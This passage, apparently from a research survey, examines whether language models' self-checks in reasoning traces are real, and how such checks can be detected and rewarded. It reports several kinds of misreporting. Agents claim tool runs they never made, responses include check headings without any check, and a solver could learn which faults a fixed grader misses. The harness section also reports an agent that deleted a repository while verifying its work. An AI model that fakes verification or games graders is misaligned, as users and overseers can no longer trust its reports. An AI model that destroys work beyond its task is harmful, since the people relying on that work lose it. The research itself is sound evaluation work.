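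The traces in this experiment mostly confirmed right answers, so they contained few examples of a check that found a mistake. A second experiment added such examples. For each of about 6,000 problems, the researchers had one trace that corrected a wrong answer and one in which every candidate answer was right. They trained models on mixtures in which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the traces contained a correction. The chance that a right answer would follow a wrong one stayed between 5.0% and 5.9% for Llama and between 3.6% and 4.6% for Qwen, with no upward trend. For Qwen, it was lowest when every training trace contained a correction.

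A model trained to imitate corrections learns how they are worded, but it may not learn to recognise its own errors, which can differ from those in the examples. This would help explain why models pick up the wording so easily through fine-tuning but still catch few of their errors.

Kang and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared two models before and after reinforcement learning. First answers improved by 7.7 points in the 7-billion-parameter model and 4.6 points in the 32-billion-parameter model, while the contribution of later checking grew by 0.1 and 0.3 points, respectively. In these two models at least, reinforcement learning did more to prevent errors than to repair them.

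### Whether outcome rewards make the reasoning matter

If outcome rewards only encourage text that helps, a model's entire reasoning may have no effect on its answers in tasks that it can learn without writing anything down. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 40 kinds of puzzle, mainly with Qwen2.5-3B, a small model that had not yet been trained to reason.

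They used early answering, with a cut after every token. Causal importance is the average difference between the model's probability for its final answer at each cut and the probability after the full trace:

causal importance = average over all cuts k of JS(pₖ, p_full)

Here JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are and is zero when they are equal. A score near zero means the model was about as likely to give its answer before reasoning as after it.

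On 19 of the 40 tasks, causal importance fell during training, and it ended below 0.1 on 18. The researchers also removed any statement of the answer from the trace and tested whether another model could work out the answer without seeing the question. This became harder on 17 tasks. In a task about manipulating a grid of numbers, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan. In geometry, by contrast, training produced concrete calculations that the model used.

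Yu and colleagues then trained the same model to answer directly, with no written reasoning. On tasks where both scores had ended low, direct answering scored 5.3 points higher on average, but on the others the reasoning version scored 18 points higher. This is good evidence that the reward makes the answer depend on the trace mainly when the model needs the trace. When the model doesn't need it, even a sound check in the trace is unlikely to affect the answer.

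The study doesn't measure self-checks separately, and even a good check lowers its score. Suppose a model reaches the right answer at the end of a 100-token trace, then spends another 100 tokens checking it properly. Cuts during the check add almost nothing to the average, so the score is roughly halved. We therefore can't use the falls in causal importance to work out how many checks were empty. This problem probably doesn't explain the result on the grid task, where the model stopped writing out the steps.

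Tasks with higher causal importance before training also tended to have higher causal importance afterward, though the correlation was moderate (0.40). On eight tasks where both scores had ended near zero, fine-tuning the model on 64 traces from a stronger model before reinforcement learning raised the final causal importance from about 0.05 to about 0.4.

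## How can one tell whether a check was carried out?

The text of a trace rarely proves that a model carried out a check, but it often shows that a check went wrong or could never have worked. Each kind of failure needs a different test. Recalculating the equations exposes wrong checks, tracing where the numbers came from exposes circular ones, and reading the logs exposes invented runs. Changing the numbers in the problem exposes methods that work only for the original numbers. Zhao and colleagues alter a step and see whether the answer changes. This tests whether the answer depends on the step, but it can't establish whether a check was carried out, because a model can do a check and then ignore it.

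### Recalculating the equations

A program can extract every equation from a trace and recompute it. Nwadike and colleagues recommend mechanical tests like this wherever possible and treat a judge's opinion as weaker evidence. On the pencil problem, the program would catch 17×3=41 wherever it appears, but it would not flag the circular check or a tick that is correct but empty.

Models trained to grade reasoning steps have a similar weakness. Lee and Yu (2026), in *Valid ≠ Necessary*, added over 20,000 true but needless steps to solutions of school problems. Some were circular, such as confirming a number by reversing the operation that produced it. They report that graders often give the added steps high marks because they are true and fit the context.

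Recalculation can also raise false alarms. *Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) gives the example of a trace that states 12×4=46 and then corrects this to 48. Hegde's program still counts the first equation as an error. A corrective check always follows a wrong result, so this kind of program may penalize traces in which checking worked.

Hegde measured how well a program can tell wrong traces from right ones using the trace alone. The traces came from LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023 that solved 27.8% of 1,319 school problems. The program checked whether the equations were true, whether the trace used the numbers in the question, whether it calculated the quantity asked for, and whether every number had a source. It was trained on labelled examples and combined these signals with the wording of the trace. Given one right and one wrong trace, it would rate the wrong one as more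 suspicious 74.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The main obstacle was that 67.1% of the wrong traces contained no false equation. Often the model had chosen the wrong plan and carried it out correctly. The program flagged only 12% of those traces, less than the 18.3% of correct traces it flagged by mistake.

### Finding out where the numbers came from

Detecting a circular check requires knowing which statements depend on which. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) describes a method that lists the earlier steps each step relies on, then tests the step against those alone. The method also identifies steps that follow correctly from a faulty premise.

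A circular check usually doesn't show up as a loop in this map, because the mapping rules don't allow loops. Under the instructions for the mapping model in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a step can't be its own premise, and under those in *DAG-Math* (2025), a step can depend only on earlier ones. In "17×23=381, 381−40=341, 341+40=381", each equation depends on the one before it, and none depends on a later one.

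The circularity appears only when we ask what the last equation is supposed to test. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) defines circular reasoning in a proof as using the target conclusion, or something equivalent to it, as a premise. The counterpart for a check is the result under test. A check compares two values, and it is circular if one is the result under test and the other comes from that same result:

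| Check | Result under test | Source of the value it is compared with | Circular? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 341+40=381 | The product, 381 | The product itself, by way of 341 | Yes |
| 341+40=381 | The subtraction, 381−40=341 | The product, found before the subtraction | No |
| 3²−11×3+24=0 | The root 3 | The zero in the problem | No |
| 5×0.8=4 | The user's answer, 4 | The 0.8, which the model got from 4÷5 | Yes |

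Luo and colleagues use a similar rule for a model that demonstrates good checking. They instruct it to get the expected result from a trusted tool, a separate implementation, or a new input whose answer follows from the task, and not from the work it is checking.

The last row of the table shows what this method misses. In the cosine problem, the model worked back from 4 to 0.8 without writing that step down, so a map of the text would accept the check as genuine. The map would also treat two appearances of 17×3=41 as separate calculations, although the same weakness in the model may have produced both.

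### Comparing claims with logs

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, automated the search for invented tool use in 13 agents with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. A simple rule flags a run if the final answer reports a tool's result or action but no tool returned any output. A model judge agreed with 96.4% of the flags, but the rule missed about a third of the cases that the judge found. No human labels are available yet to show whether the rule or the judge was right. The rule also can't catch an agent that runs one test and reports two.

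To catch more, Gurram compared the values in each answer with what the correct tool calls should have returned, which was possible because the simulated tools are predictable. Three people, who saw only a description of the task, had also judged 85 of the runs that this method could assess. They disagreed with the automatic verdict on 18. The tool records supported the automatic verdict in 16 of these and were ambiguous in the other two. In eight of the 18, the people had accepted a plausible result that the agent described without running anything.

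A model that falsely reports running a tool may have tried to run it. In 462 of 469 runs in which a commercial model executed no tool, the model had written a tool request and a final answer together. The surrounding software gave priority to the answer and ended the run before the tool could start. The open model Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs with this software and in 93.5% with its native tool-calling format.

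Logs can be incomplete too. *Hearsay* (2026) compared the tool calls that a model sent with the record saved by SWE-agent, a program for running coding agents. Of 412 calls, 37 were missing from the record. SWE-agent had discarded 21 because the model sent several calls at once, and 14 because they contained an argument that SWE-agent rejects. The other two are unexplained. An investigator should therefore look at the raw exchange between the model and the software before concluding from a missing entry that the model made something up.

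### VeryTrace: several tests in one system

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) translates a whole trace into a formal language that a program can partly execute. In the first of two stages, a model reads only the problem and lists its facts, assumptions, goal and constraints (conditions the solution must meet). For the pencil problem, the facts would be 17 boxes, 23 pencils in each and 40 given away, and one constraint might be that the number left can't be negative.

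The first stage hides the trace from the translator, which might otherwise leave out a constraint that the trace violates. A model then reads the trace and turns each step into a calculation, an assumption, a deduction or a conclusion, together with the earlier claims it relies on. Combining the stages lowered accuracy on competition mathematics and planning tasks but slightly raised it on questions about family relationships.

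The system then applies four tests:

| Test | What it asks | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Does each step have the required parts and rely only on earlier claims? | A program |
| Constraints | Do the problem's conditions hold throughout, or at the end? | A program for conditions written as formulas, a model for the rest |
| Steps | Are the calculations right, and do the deductions and assumptions hold? | A program for most calculations, a model for deductions and assumptions |
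| Conclusion | Does the answer follow from the earlier claims? | A model, which assumes that those claims are valid |

The share of tests that a program can handle depends on the problem. On AIME 2025, a program handled 80.7% of the calculation tests but only 10.8% of the constraint tests. On the questions about family relationships, a program handled less than 3% of each kind, and nearly all the testing depended on a model's judgement.

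Zhong and colleagues also tested the verifier by itself on school problems with known errors. It passed 88.6% of the sound solutions and 9.7% of the faulty ones, a discriminating power of about 9. The terminal agents' own checks had a discriminating power of 2.3, but the school problems were also much easier to verify.

When the verifier found a fault, the system reported it to the solving model, which could revise its work up to five times. One reasoning model went from 25 to 27 correct answers on the 30 AIME problems. It got 25 when model judges replaced the mechanical tests of constraints and calculations. The planning tasks give better evidence that the mechanical part helps, since the full system solved 271 of 300 and the version with model judges solved 260.

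VeryTrace has no separate category for self-checks, which limits its use for studying them. If the translator turns "17×23=391 ✓" into a calculation, the program multiplies the numbers and passes the step. This shows that the equation is true, but not whether the model did the calculation. VeryTrace also had the solving model write numbered steps with their premises. An ordinary trace, with its false starts and retractions, would probably be harder to translate.

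### Changing the numbers in the problem

A correct method should still work when the numbers change. The password formula, for example, fails as soon as someone tries it on week 1. Hegde's second method automates the idea without needing an answer key:

1. A program turns the trace into a formula by matching its numbers to quantities in the question or to earlier results.
2. It changes one number in the question.
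3. It runs the formula to find the answer that the trace's method predicts.
4. The model answers the changed question from scratch.
5. If the two answers agree, the test supports the trace. Otherwise it refutes it.

In one problem, ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Their owner eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each, so she makes $18. The model calculated 16×3=48, 48−3=45, 45−4=41 and 2×41=82. All four equations are true, but the answer is wrong. When the price rose to $5, the trace's formula gave $205, but the model answered $450. The trace failed the test because these two answers differed. Both were wrong, since the correct answer was $45.

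The test applies only if the trace uses the changed number, the number occurs once in the question, and the new question still makes sense. This left 937 of the 1,319 questions, and the first trace had a readable answer on 847 of them:

| Result of the test | Right traces (268) | Wrong traces (579) |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | 146 (54.5%) | 95 (16.4%) |
| Refuted | 122 (45.5%) | 484 (83.6%) |

The test's discriminating power is therefore about 3.3. Of all the traces, 31.6% were right, compared with 60.6% of those the test supported. Refutation is weaker evidence, because the model got only 28.6% of the changed questions right, and a wrong answer to a changed question can make a good trace look bad. Still, the test refuted 81.4% of the traces with a wrong plan or a misread question, which recalculation rarely finds. The test would miss a mistake that the model makes on both the original and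 the changed question, and stronger models may be more consistent in their mistakes.

Finding failures did little to repair them. Hegde had the model retry the 540 questions that the first, text-only detector flagged. The retries fixed 58 of 473 wrong answers (12.3%) and spoiled 50 of 67 right ones (74.6%), a net gain of eight. With these rates, retrying pays only if more than

0.746 ÷ (0.123 + 0.746) = 85.9%

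of the flagged answers are wrong. The detector reached 87.6%. Using the changed-problem test to choose between the first and second answers gained 15 questions, which could be chance. Hegde estimates that even a perfect detector would have gained only about 66 with the same number of retries. A stronger model might repair far more of its errors, so these rates shouldn't be carried over to current ones.

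### One trace through every method

The trace "17×20=350, 17×3=41, total 391, ✓", in which two errors cancel, shows how much the methods differ. In the table, the trace goes on to subtract 40 and answers 351.

| Method | What it flags | What happens to the tick |
|---|---|---|
| Recalculation | 350 and 41 | It passes, since 17×23 is 391 |
| Dependency map | A total that rests on two faulty steps | It has no working of its own, but nothing is circular |
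| Log | Nothing, since the trace claims no run | Nothing |
| VeryTrace | 350 and 41, in the step test | The translator drops it, or the program recalculates it and passes it |
| Changed problem | Nothing | The test ignores it |

The changed-problem test supports this trace. With 18 boxes, the trace's formula gives 18×20+18×3−40=374, which is correct and matches the answer a competent model would give. The test examines only the plan and recalculates each step, so both slips disappear. The plan, splitting 23 into 20 and 3, was sound.

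No method establishes whether the model multiplied 17 by 23 without writing it down, so a careful system needs a way to leave such questions open. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) combines the validity of the steps, their support for the answer, and their effect on it into a score. The method gives no score if it can't make enough suitable alterations to measure that effect. The default minimum is two.

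### Headings without checks

The easiest thing to measure is whether a response looks as if it contains a check, and this can be very misleading. Yin (2026), in *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints*, gave five small and medium-sized models three flawed reports to evaluate:

- A shop recommends advertising pet food to all customers because those who buy it spend more, but pet owners also have higher incomes.
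- An app team boasts of a satisfaction score of 4.6 out of 5, but only 0.32% of users replied, most of them daily users.
- A consulting firm derives rules for success from 200 successful startups without looking at any that failed.

Some prompts asked only for a conclusion. Others contained a seven-step protocol that told the model to make a prediction, carry out and audit its work, verify key results by another method, and state the limits of its conclusion.

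Yin recorded whether a response had a section on predictions or limits, and separately rated how much checking the response contained. The lowest level was for responses with no real analysis, the middle level for those that made a useful judgement or found a flaw, and the highest for those that included a diagnostic check, such as a simulation, a sensitivity analysis or a calculation of what would happen under different assumptions. Repeating the report's figures did not count.

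Counting section headings does not show whether a check was carried out. For the four larger models, all 60 responses contained the expected sections under the protocol, and none did under the simple prompt. But only one of the 60 responses carried out a diagnostic check, the same number as without the protocol.

That one check was flawed. The model calculated a margin of error for the satisfaction score by assuming a standard deviation of 1 and got 0.032, although its own formula gives about 0.035. Even a correct margin would not have helped, because the problem was that daily users were overrepresented. Another response, rated at the middle level, pointed out that the startup study had sampled only successes, which is the flaw that matters. A rubric should record separately whether a check was carried out and whether it found the fault.

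Two AI raters, DeepSeek and Doubao, scored the responses. DeepSeek found diagnostic checks in six of the 60 protocol responses and Doubao in one, and one remained after a review of the disagreements. Across all 300 responses to these reports, the raters agreed on the level 97.3% of the time, but agreement was easy because nearly all responses belonged to the same level. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

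The sample is also small. The 60 responses come from four models attempting three tasks five times each, and all seven diagnostic checks in the full set of 300 came from the satisfaction survey. Even if the 60 responses were independent, a count of one would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%. The models date from 2024 and had no reasoning training. The study is therefore better evidence about measurement than about how often current models check their work.

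### A scheme for labelling checks

A reader can label the checks in a trace by answering the same questions about each one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends that a claim of verification state what was checked and where, separately from confidence and correctness. The scheme below also separates them.

| Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|
| Where does the check begin and end? | From the words that announce it to its verdict |
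| Which result does it test? | The number or claim, or "unclear" |
| How much of the work is visible? | All, some, none, or in a log |
| Are its statements true? | Yes, no, or unknown |
| Where does the value used for comparison come from? | The problem, a tool, a different method, the same method again, the result itself, or nowhere |
| Which likely error would it miss? | Name one, if possible |
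| What does the evidence show, and what verdict does the model give? | Pass, fail or neither, recorded separately |
| What happens to the result? | It stays right, stays wrong, becomes right or becomes wrong |

Identifying a check requires a firm rule. Long and colleagues count a step as reflection only if it explicitly refers to the model's own reasoning, which excludes plain calculations. This rule works for finding where a check starts, but the calculations that follow must be counted as part of the same check. Otherwise, the label will cover only the sentence announcing the check.

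How much to trust a passed check depends mostly on where the comparison comes from. *Grading the Graders* (Yin, 2026) ranks checks by this source, from a model's bare statement that it checked something up to formal proof. The ranking doesn't count a second language model's answer as independent, because its errors may have the same causes as the first model's. Yin also points out that substituting a root into an equation confirms that root but can't show that there are no others.

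The seventh question has two parts because a model can misread its own evidence. When labelling agents' checks, Luo and colleagues count an error as exposed if the output visibly contradicts the task, even if the agent doesn't notice at first.

The answers determine whether a check is wrong, circular, weak, unexecuted or sound. A reader should use "unexecuted" only when a complete log contradicts the claim. If the text merely shows no work and there is no log, the honest label is "no work shown". A check can also have more than one label:

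| Passage | Work visible | Value for comparison | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "17×3=41, and 340+41=381. Good." | All | Same method again | Wrong |
| "341+40=381, which matches." | All | The product itself | Circular for the product, sound for the subtraction |
| "The product must end in 1, and 381 does." | All | A different method | Weak, since it misses errors in the tens digit |
| "17×23=391 ✓" | None | Nowhere | No work shown |
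| "I ran this in Python and got 381", with no run in a complete log | None | Nowhere | Unexecuted |
| "10×23=230, 7×23=161, total 391." | All | A different method | Sound |

Two people should label the same traces independently and report their agreement for each label, since high overall agreement can hide disagreement about rare labels. Luo and colleagues gave three model judges detailed instructions and complete logs, but all three agreed on whether an agent had checked its solution, and with what outcome, in only 85% of runs.

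## Can prompting or training make models check properly?

Prompting and training can both help. A prompt can get a model to fix an answer already known to be wrong, but it is much less reliable when nobody knows which answers are wrong. Training can make a model far better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, though this has usually improved the final answers only a little. For coding agents, a separate checker that runs its own tests has worked better than asking the agent to check again.

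### Asking for deeper reflection

The most encouraging result for prompting comes from Chen and colleagues, who had found that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ corrected hardly any wrong answers on their own. They took 62 of these uncorrected answers and cut each trace off right after the answer. They then prompted the model with instructions and examples to look for the cause of the failure, consider what it could have done differently, and change its strategy. The models corrected 43 of the 62 answers (69%).

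This prompt gave the models a strong hint, because a request to explain a failure implies that there was one, and all 62 answers were wrong. *BiVerify* (Zou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which models often failed to find errors in reasoning but could correct them once the errors had been located.

Chen and colleagues don't report testing the prompt on right answers, so we don't know how many it would make wrong. In one of their comparisons, DeepSeek-R1 got 86.6% of its answers right. If the prompt followed every answer and fixed 69% of the wrong ones, accuracy would rise by about 9 points, but making 11% of the right answers wrong would cancel that gain. Hegde's much weaker model changed three quarters of the right answers it retried to wrong ones. A plain request to start again might also have fixed some of the 43 wrong answers, but the experiment didn't test this.

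In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Han, Di and colleagues (2026) tested Self-Refine, a prompting method in which a model criticises and revises its own answer, on both right and wrong answers. Over eight sets of problems, average accuracy fell from 43.6% to 38.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, barely changed for Qwen2.5-3B, and fell from 24.7% to 8.6% for Llama 3.1-8B. Bad checking cannot explain all of Llama's drop, because the model scored 9% on a set of multiple-choice science questions, well below what guessing would give. Many of its responses probably lacked a readable answer.

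More elaborate instructions are no guarantee either. The seven-step protocol described earlier produced the headings of a check far more often than a check.

### Rewarding the right verdict

When a solution is right, an outcome reward gives the same credit to real and empty checks in it. One remedy is to reward the model for judging answers correctly, as *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* does with three small Qwen2.5 models. Each model answers each question several times, and a program marks the answers against a key. The model then sees the question with one of its answers, judges whether the answer is right, and earns a reward if its judgment matches the program's.

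If 90% of the answers were right, a model could get 90% of the reward by approving every answer. The researchers therefore used equal numbers of right and wrong answers, so a model that approves everything gets only 50%.

This training never rewarded the models for solving a problem, yet they solved about as many as models trained with an outcome reward (38.4% against 38.9% for the largest). They also wrote much less, with the largest averaging 1,152 tokens instead of 4,458. The paper takes this as a sign that the models had stopped writing useless checks. That may be partly true, but training on verdicts also does little to reward longer solutions.

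A test in which models continue from flawed openings gives better evidence. The researchers collected Qwen2.5-7B's solutions to 1,545 problems, used GPT-4.1 to insert mistakes into the opening steps, and had each model continue from there. The model trained on verdicts reached the right answer clearly more often than the original model, while the one trained with an outcome reward barely improved on the original. As in other experiments with planted errors, a model could succeed by ignoring the faulty opening and solving the problem from scratch.

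The paper argues that learning to solve problems doesn't teach a model to check answers. Its figures support this for the two smaller models but not for the largest. When the models judged another model's solutions, verdict training raised the smallest one's accuracy from 46% to 62%, while outcome training left it at 46%. For the largest model, the two kinds of training gave almost the same accuracy, 70% and 69%.

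### Approving fewer wrong answers

Han and colleagues train a model to write an answer and then a critique that ends in a verdict of T or F. After an F, the model must write a revised answer. In the first stage of reinforcement learning, it earns rewards for following this format, for a right first answer, and for a correct verdict.

They report the quality of the verdicts as precision and recall. Precision is the share of approved answers that are right, and recall is the share of right answers that the model approves. The table below uses 1,000 imaginary answers, 300 of them right, with counts chosen to fit the figures for Qwen2.5-7B:

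| | Right answers approved (of 300) | Wrong answers approved (of 700) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 279 | 403 | 41% | 93% |
| After the first stage | 227 | 75 | 75% | 76% |

Before training, the model approved nearly all its right answers and more than half of its wrong ones. Based on these counts, the discriminating power of its approval rises from 1.6 to about 7 with training. The published percentages are averages over several problem sets, so the true values may differ somewhat. The comparison doesn't include a model trained only on outcomes, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from rewarding the verdict.

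The price is that the trained model rejects about a quarter of its right answers, and may spoil them when it revises. A second stage of training therefore scores the revisions. Adding the reward for the final answer to the values in the paper's appendix, and leaving out the reward for format, gives these totals:

| First answer | What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Leaves it alone | 1.0 |
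| Wrong | Corrects it | 0.9 |
| Right | Revises it and stays right | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Leaves it alone | 0 |
| Wrong | Revises it and stays wrong | −0.3 |
| Right | Revises it and makes it wrong | −0.5 |

This scheme has an awkward consequence. A model that has found an error it can't repair scores 0 if it approves the answer anyway and −0.3 if it rejects it and fails to fix it. If q is the chance of a successful repair, rejecting a wrong answer pays only when

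0.9q − 0.3(1 − q) > 0, or q > 25%.

Most estimates of the catch rate on hard mathematics are below 10%, so this reward may discourage honest verdicts on such problems. The precision and recall figures come from the end of the first stage, before this reward applied.

After both stages, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 48.0% on the eight sets of problems, compared with 46.7% for the best alternative training. The other two models gained less than a point. Much better verdicts led to only slightly better answers, perhaps because these models still couldn't repair many of the errors they found.

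A gentler approach is to train the model to state how confident it is. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification*, had small models answer each question ten times, then trained them to report the percentage of those answers that were right. The training covered only the confidence score, not the reasoning or the answer. Afterwards, 20% of one model's solutions to school problems contained visible self-checking, up from under 1.5%. The checking appeared mostly where the model's confidence was low. Its accuracy rose from 68.7% to 71.3%, but most of that gain disappeared when the training targets were random scores. The training doesn't reward text that looks like checking, so the model has no direct incentive to fake it. But Jang and colleagues only counted passages that looked like checking and didn't measure how many errors those passages caught.

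### Rewarding sound reasoning

Verdict rewards still don't penalize false positive solutions, because they treat any right answer as a success. Mang and colleagues addressed this by scoring the whole solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a rubric for each problem, listing what a sound solution has to do, such as showing that x isn't zero before dividing by it. It also graded sample solutions from 0 to 10, and a small model learned to imitate these grades. The small model's score then replaced the outcome reward in training.

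After rubric training, the model reached a right answer with reasoning that Gemini accepted on 62.6% of AIME problems, up from 26.7%, when given 1,024 attempts at each. Miracle steps, where the right result appears after invalid working, fell from 175 to 50. Cases of neglected preconditions, such as dividing by a possible zero, fell from 232 to 113. Human annotators' verdicts suggest a smaller improvement, with the share of false positives among right answers falling from about 38% to about a third. The two measures aren't directly comparable. Gemini had also written the rubrics and supplied the training grades, which could have biased its verdicts, but Mang and colleagues compared them with human ones and found no bias towards the rubric-trained model.

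The reward also fails to penalize some bad reasoning. Of the correct answers that the small model scored 10 out of 10, 17.6% still had faulty reasoning. Because the grader stays fixed while the solver improves, the solver can learn which faults the grader overlooks.

### Checking the checker

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes training that rewards a model for assessing its own proofs honestly. The researchers had noticed that when a model wrote and assessed a proof in one response, it tended to call the proof correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws.

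DeepSeek first trained that verifier. Mathematicians graded proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound overall, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fundamentally flawed), and the verifier received a higher reward the closer its grade was to theirs. But it could grade a flawed proof correctly while inventing the flaws it reported. DeepSeek therefore added a second checker, the meta-verifier, to test whether the reported flaws existed and justified the grade. It trained the meta-verifier on examples of the verifier's work that experts had graded. It then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score, so a correct grade with made-up reasons received little reward.

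The average quality score of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its grades stayed equally accurate. The meta-verifier produced both quality scores and part of the reward, so the rise is weaker evidence than new ratings from the mathematicians would have been.

The model that writes the proofs must follow each one with a self-assessment. Its reward, if it keeps to the format, is

reward = 0.76 × grade of the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assigned grade × quality of the self-assessment

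Accuracy here is 1 minus the gap between the model's own grade and the verifier's. If an honest self-assessment gets full marks for quality, the rewards are:

| Verifier's grade | Model's own grade | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 to 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

This reward gives a model 0.24 for admitting that its proof has failed, whereas an outcome reward would give it nothing. The model can get more by finding and fixing the flaw before it finishes.

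For the hardest problems, the final model started with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then refined the best ones until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians who graded the results found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The proofs that fully solved a problem had passed every check, and the model typically identified real flaws in its work on the problems it didn't fully solve.

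This is the best evidence from the training results that a model can learn to check properly, because people confirmed the outcome. Sixty-four checks by one model can all miss the same errors, but they can't have missed much on these problems. However, the checks were separate passes over finished proofs, so we can't infer from this result how sound the checks inside an ordinary reasoning trace are.

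### How a reward for checking can go wrong

A reward for checking can still go to text that only looks like checking. In the first stage of Han and colleagues' training, the reward depends only on the critique's final T or F. The confidence experiment suggests that a model can also learn to estimate its chance of being right. It could write a plausible critique of "17×23=391", base the T on that estimate, and get the full reward without doing the multiplication in the text.

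The meta-verifier closes part of this gap because it reads the analysis and penalises invented flaws. But a correct proof has no flaws to report, so "no issues found" may earn the same reward whether the model read the proof carefully or not at all. A model can't succeed by approving everything, because it would lose reward on its flawed proofs. It has to distinguish good proofs from bad ones, but it doesn't have to show how. Such rewards are therefore least able to detect an empty check when the result is right, as it is in most self-checks.

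### Checks from outside

A program's output doesn't depend on the model's prediction of it, and a log shows whether the program ran. Such tests avoid much of the problem with rewards, as long as someone picks the right thing to test.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, compared 17 ways of adding checks to coding agents. They ran seven recent models on about thirty tasks from each of two benchmarks, Terminal-Bench (work at a command line) and SWE-bench Verified (fixing reported faults in software). The table shows the range of average gains for each group of designs, in percentage points:

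| Who checks, and when | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, told at the start to check | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 |
| The agent, reminded while working | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 |
| The agent, sent back when it tries to finish | +0.7 to +6.0 | −0.5 to +6.2 |
| A separate critic, before the work is accepted | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 |

The critic was another model, cheaper per token than all but one of the agents. It started afresh and was given the task, the agent's changes and, in two of the four designs, the record of the agent's run. It then ran its own tests and reported the results. Using the critic raised the total cost by 13% to 25% on Terminal-Bench and by at most 4% on SWE-bench Verified. Rejecting the agent's first attempt to finish raised it by about 50% to 75%, because the agent often did a lot of new work.

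In one task, an agent wrote a search pattern for dates in a log file, ran a real but weak test, and declared the job done. The critic tried a line in which the date came before the network address, and the pattern missed the date. In another task, the agent's program matched an older COBOL program on every case the agent tried, but differed from it when the critic tested a subtraction that went below zero.

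The critic was a different model from the agents, had a fresh context, and had instructions to run its own tests, so we can't tell from the study which of these differences mattered most. One critic with one round of review gave 62.7% accuracy on Terminal-Bench, and four critics gave only 65.8%, as we would expect if critics based on the same model tend to miss the same errors.

Checking with tools can also do damage. One agent had a working deployment, deleted the repository to prepare another test, and lost a component that it failed to restore properly. The same model passed the task when it was not told to verify.

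Zou and colleagues' system for mathematics, BiVerify, first works backwards from the answer to the conditions of the problem, then goes forward through the reasoning step by step. Software outside the model does the exact algebra and arithmetic, and the system accepts an answer only if the same solution passes both checks.

The pencil problem shows why the backward check doesn't have to be circular. Adding 40 to the wrong answer, 341, gives 381, which matches the trace's own product. Dividing 381 by the 17 boxes then gives about 22.4 pencils per box, but the problem gives 23. This exposes the error because the check ends at a number from the problem. If the answer were right, the backward check would pass even if the working contained two errors that cancelled out, and only the forward check could find those.

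On 170 competition problems, BiVerify's average accuracy was 13.5 points higher than that of the best published method in the comparison. It corrected more wrong answers than either direction did alone, without spoiling materially more right ones. The language model still decides what to calculate and whether the results count as a pass, so a check can go wrong even when all the arithmetic is exact.

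Proof assistants rely less on the model to check its own work. These programs accept a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, so they would reject 17×20=350 even in a solution with the right answer. Someone still has to state the problem correctly, because a proof assistant would also accept a valid proof that 17×32−40=504 when the question was how many pencils are in 17 boxes of 23.

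### Leaving out useless checks

If most checks change nothing, another option is to skip some of them. Long and colleagues built a system for this from the roughly 10,000 rechecks that GPT-5 had judged. When a model starts a new recheck, the system looks up the 30 most similar ones. If more than 80% of those had found no error, it inserts a sentence telling the model that the result needs no further checking. The table compares this with stopping every recheck that the system detects:

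| Model | All rechecks: accuracy | All rechecks: length | Selected rechecks: accuracy | Selected rechecks: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −1.4 points | −11.4% | +0.5 points | −8.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | −2.5 points | −11.0% | −0.9 points | −7.8% |
| QwQ-32B | −1.7 points | −12.7% | +0.6 points | −8.9% |

Selective suppression keeps most of the savings and loses little or no accuracy. Its accuracy gains of about half a point are small enough to be chance. The paper's abstract claims savings of up to 20.3% with accuracy maintained, but in its table that figure comes from stopping every recheck on MATH500, which lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. The selective method saved at most 16.8%.

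The inserted sentence is itself a verdict made without a test. Long and colleagues found that phrases such as "is correct" ended a recheck more reliably than "No need to check", which sometimes led to more checking. An empty approval can therefore stop a model from examining a result, and the same may happen when the model writes the approval itself.

Making checks work can also shorten output. Because Han and colleagues taught their models to stop after approving an answer, output on MATH500 was up to half as long as with other training methods. Suppression leaves the model's ability to check unchanged. It treats a recheck as unnecessary if similar ones rarely changed anything, but that could be because the model seldom makes mistakes there or because its rechecks seldom find them. If a model multiplying 17 by 23 keeps repeating 17×3=41, its rechecks will never change the product, and the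 system will learn to skip them. Skipping them saves a few tokens, but a recheck that split 17 instead of 23 would have caught the mistake.
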